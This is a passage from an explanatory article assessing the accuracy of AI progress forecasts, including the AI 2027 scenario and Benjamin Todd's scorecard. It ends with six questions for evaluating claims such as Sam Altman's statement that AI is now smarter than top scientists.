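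Musk went further on 22 November, two days after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, and said that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. If superintelligence means surpassing people at everything, LeCun's example refutes Musk. It doesn't show that AI is weak at mathematics, and Musk had some evidence of AI's strength there, although Alpöge and Claude had found the Riemann proof together.

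### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is unusually easy to grade because it includes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their own numerical predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario places two years after publication would happen after about three years.

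The average hides large differences:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The first $500 billion valuation came in October 2025 instead of June.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

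The lower figure for time horizons is the better measure of the published forecast, because readers saw the faulty curve. The grade also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, but counting every prediction equally raises the mean from about 65% to 75%.

By August, with more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario, though this applies to one measure at one company.

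Naam reaches nearly the opposite verdict. He calculates that the scenario overstates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. That gap is about seven doublings, so real work would be over two years behind even if the length doubled every four months. But the scenario based its curve on METR's test tasks and warned that real work might be different, as Naam acknowledges. His figure is a fairer criticism of people who used the curve to predict ordinary work than of the scenario itself.

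Many readers also took the title for a firm prediction. The scenario described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which came earlier than their median forecasts. As late as August 2026, their medians for an "automated coder", a lesser milestone than AGI, were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070.

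### Forecasts that expected too little

Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, makes the broadest case that people underestimated AI. In March 2025 he argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and finds that even his own were mostly too low.

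| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
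| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most. He concludes that superforecasters and the public were furthest behind, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's latest forecast of two to three years were off by the same ratio, AGI would arrive between 2028 and 2035.

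Todd blames one of his errors on adding where he should have multiplied. Suppose a score doubles from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects it to gain another two points every six months will predict 12% after another two years, but if it keeps doubling, it will reach 64%. A score can't keep doubling as it nears 100%, so this mistake matters most while scores are still very low.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months later. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted this kind of progress in July 2025, a forecast Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

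Forecasters also underestimated AI's ability to forecast. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one or two. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched them on the institute's own set of questions. That September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

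One forecaster who had dismissed language models changed his mind a year later in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but he cautions that contests involving them are more like exhibition matches than strict tests of who is better.

### Does Todd's scorecard hold up?

Other sources support most of the outcomes Todd reports. Epoch AI puts the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 at 40.7%. Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. The latest run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $131 billion, well above the superforecasters' forecast of $90 billion but far below Todd's of $225 billion.

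The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* supports Todd's ranking of superforecasters, though it doesn't confirm each forecast he quotes. It reports on an earlier tournament, in which language models scored much higher on three benchmarks than participants had expected. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most.

In the institute's later data, experts were still too cautious about mathematics, but by much less than the 2054 date suggests. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. The panel answered later than the researchers in the 2024 survey, and its question also counted help given to people.

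"Almost everyone" is also too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a separate survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right. Respondents' forecasts were about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, and 20 points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. Their forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were seven points too high.

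Todd's choice of questions favours his conclusion because his scorecard consists largely of benchmarks. An analysis of older Metaculus forecasts, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment and economic output by now, and they were right.

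The misses in his table are also not independent. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who guessed wrong about that would have been too low on several tests at once, so several of the misses may come from the same mistake.

His reputation is also at stake, since he built much of his public case on the claim that AGI could come soon. But he publishes his own bad forecasts, and others can easily check most of the outcomes.

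Critics sometimes call a forecast too cautious before its date has arrived. In 2020 Cotra published a forecast of AGI centred on the 2050s, based on how much computing power AGI might need. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls that forecast twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived by most definitions, so this verdict compares an old forecast with newer ones rather than with what happened.

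### How claims drift away from measurements

Both sides can change what AGI means without learning anything new about what machines can do. Musser recalls that when computers beat people at chess and Go, researchers changed the distinction between human and machine intelligence so that machines still fell short. Huang loosened the definition when he counted one successful app as AGI.

People can also choose which test to cite. From the survey that Epoch AI examined, a sceptic could cite only SWE-bench Verified to argue that AI had fallen short of expectations, while an enthusiast could cite only Cybench to argue that it had exceeded them. Reporting can also be selective within a single test. Much of the press reported Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 but left out its 62.7% on the standard harness.

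People can easily turn an impressive result into a claim about typical performance. In the interview where he said AGI was 70 to 80% complete, Brockman described a physicist who had been working on a problem for some time and got a solution from OpenAI's model in 12 hours. He also said that new models had gone from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%. OpenAI later reported that its agents had a 23% success rate in March 2026 on research tasks of two to four hours. Both figures could be true if most of the tasks Brockman had in mind were short, but a listener would probably expect a success rate far above 23% on the longer ones.

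Hinton predicted that software would read scans better than radiologists and concluded that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Even if he was right about the software, a machine's skill at one part of a job doesn't mean the job will disappear. If software did half of a radiologist's work and cheaper scans led doctors to order twice as many, hospitals would need as many radiologists as before. AI Forecast Ledger makes a similar mistake in reverse when it grades his claim about accuracy by counting radiologists.

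Sceptics make a similar error when they treat one disappointing model as the limit of a whole method. In October 2025 Marcus argued that the gains from scaling had begun to fade, citing Meta's Llama 4, which "fell off the curve", and GPT-5, which was "just okay". He had predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users did complain when it came out. But GPT-5 was a poor test of what more pretraining could do, because it probably had less pretraining than GPT-4.5. The loss of OpenAI's models fell steeply the next year.

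### Six questions to ask about a new claim

Altman said at a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2026 that AI was now smarter than the best scientists in most respects, whereas at the start of the year it had been less smart in most respects, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени* (2026).

1. What does the claim mean, and what would show that it was false? Altman gave no definition of "smarter", so listeners have to supply one.
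2. Which test supports it? He offered no specific evidence. OpenAI's proofs are the best available, but they concern mathematics, which is only one part of science.
3. Under what conditions did the system succeed? For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's staff steered thousands of copies of a model.
4. Has anyone independent checked the result? Lean can check a formal proof. For less exact work the findings are worse: METR's staff considered none of the AI evaluations that models designed for them useful.
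5. How often does the system succeed in ordinary use? OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October. Altman's claim is therefore plausible for parts of mathematics but unsupported for research as a whole.
6. What does the speaker gain if people believe it? OpenAI was trying to raise $20 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public. Sceptics can have interests too, since LeCun's company needs investors who doubt that language models will be enough.
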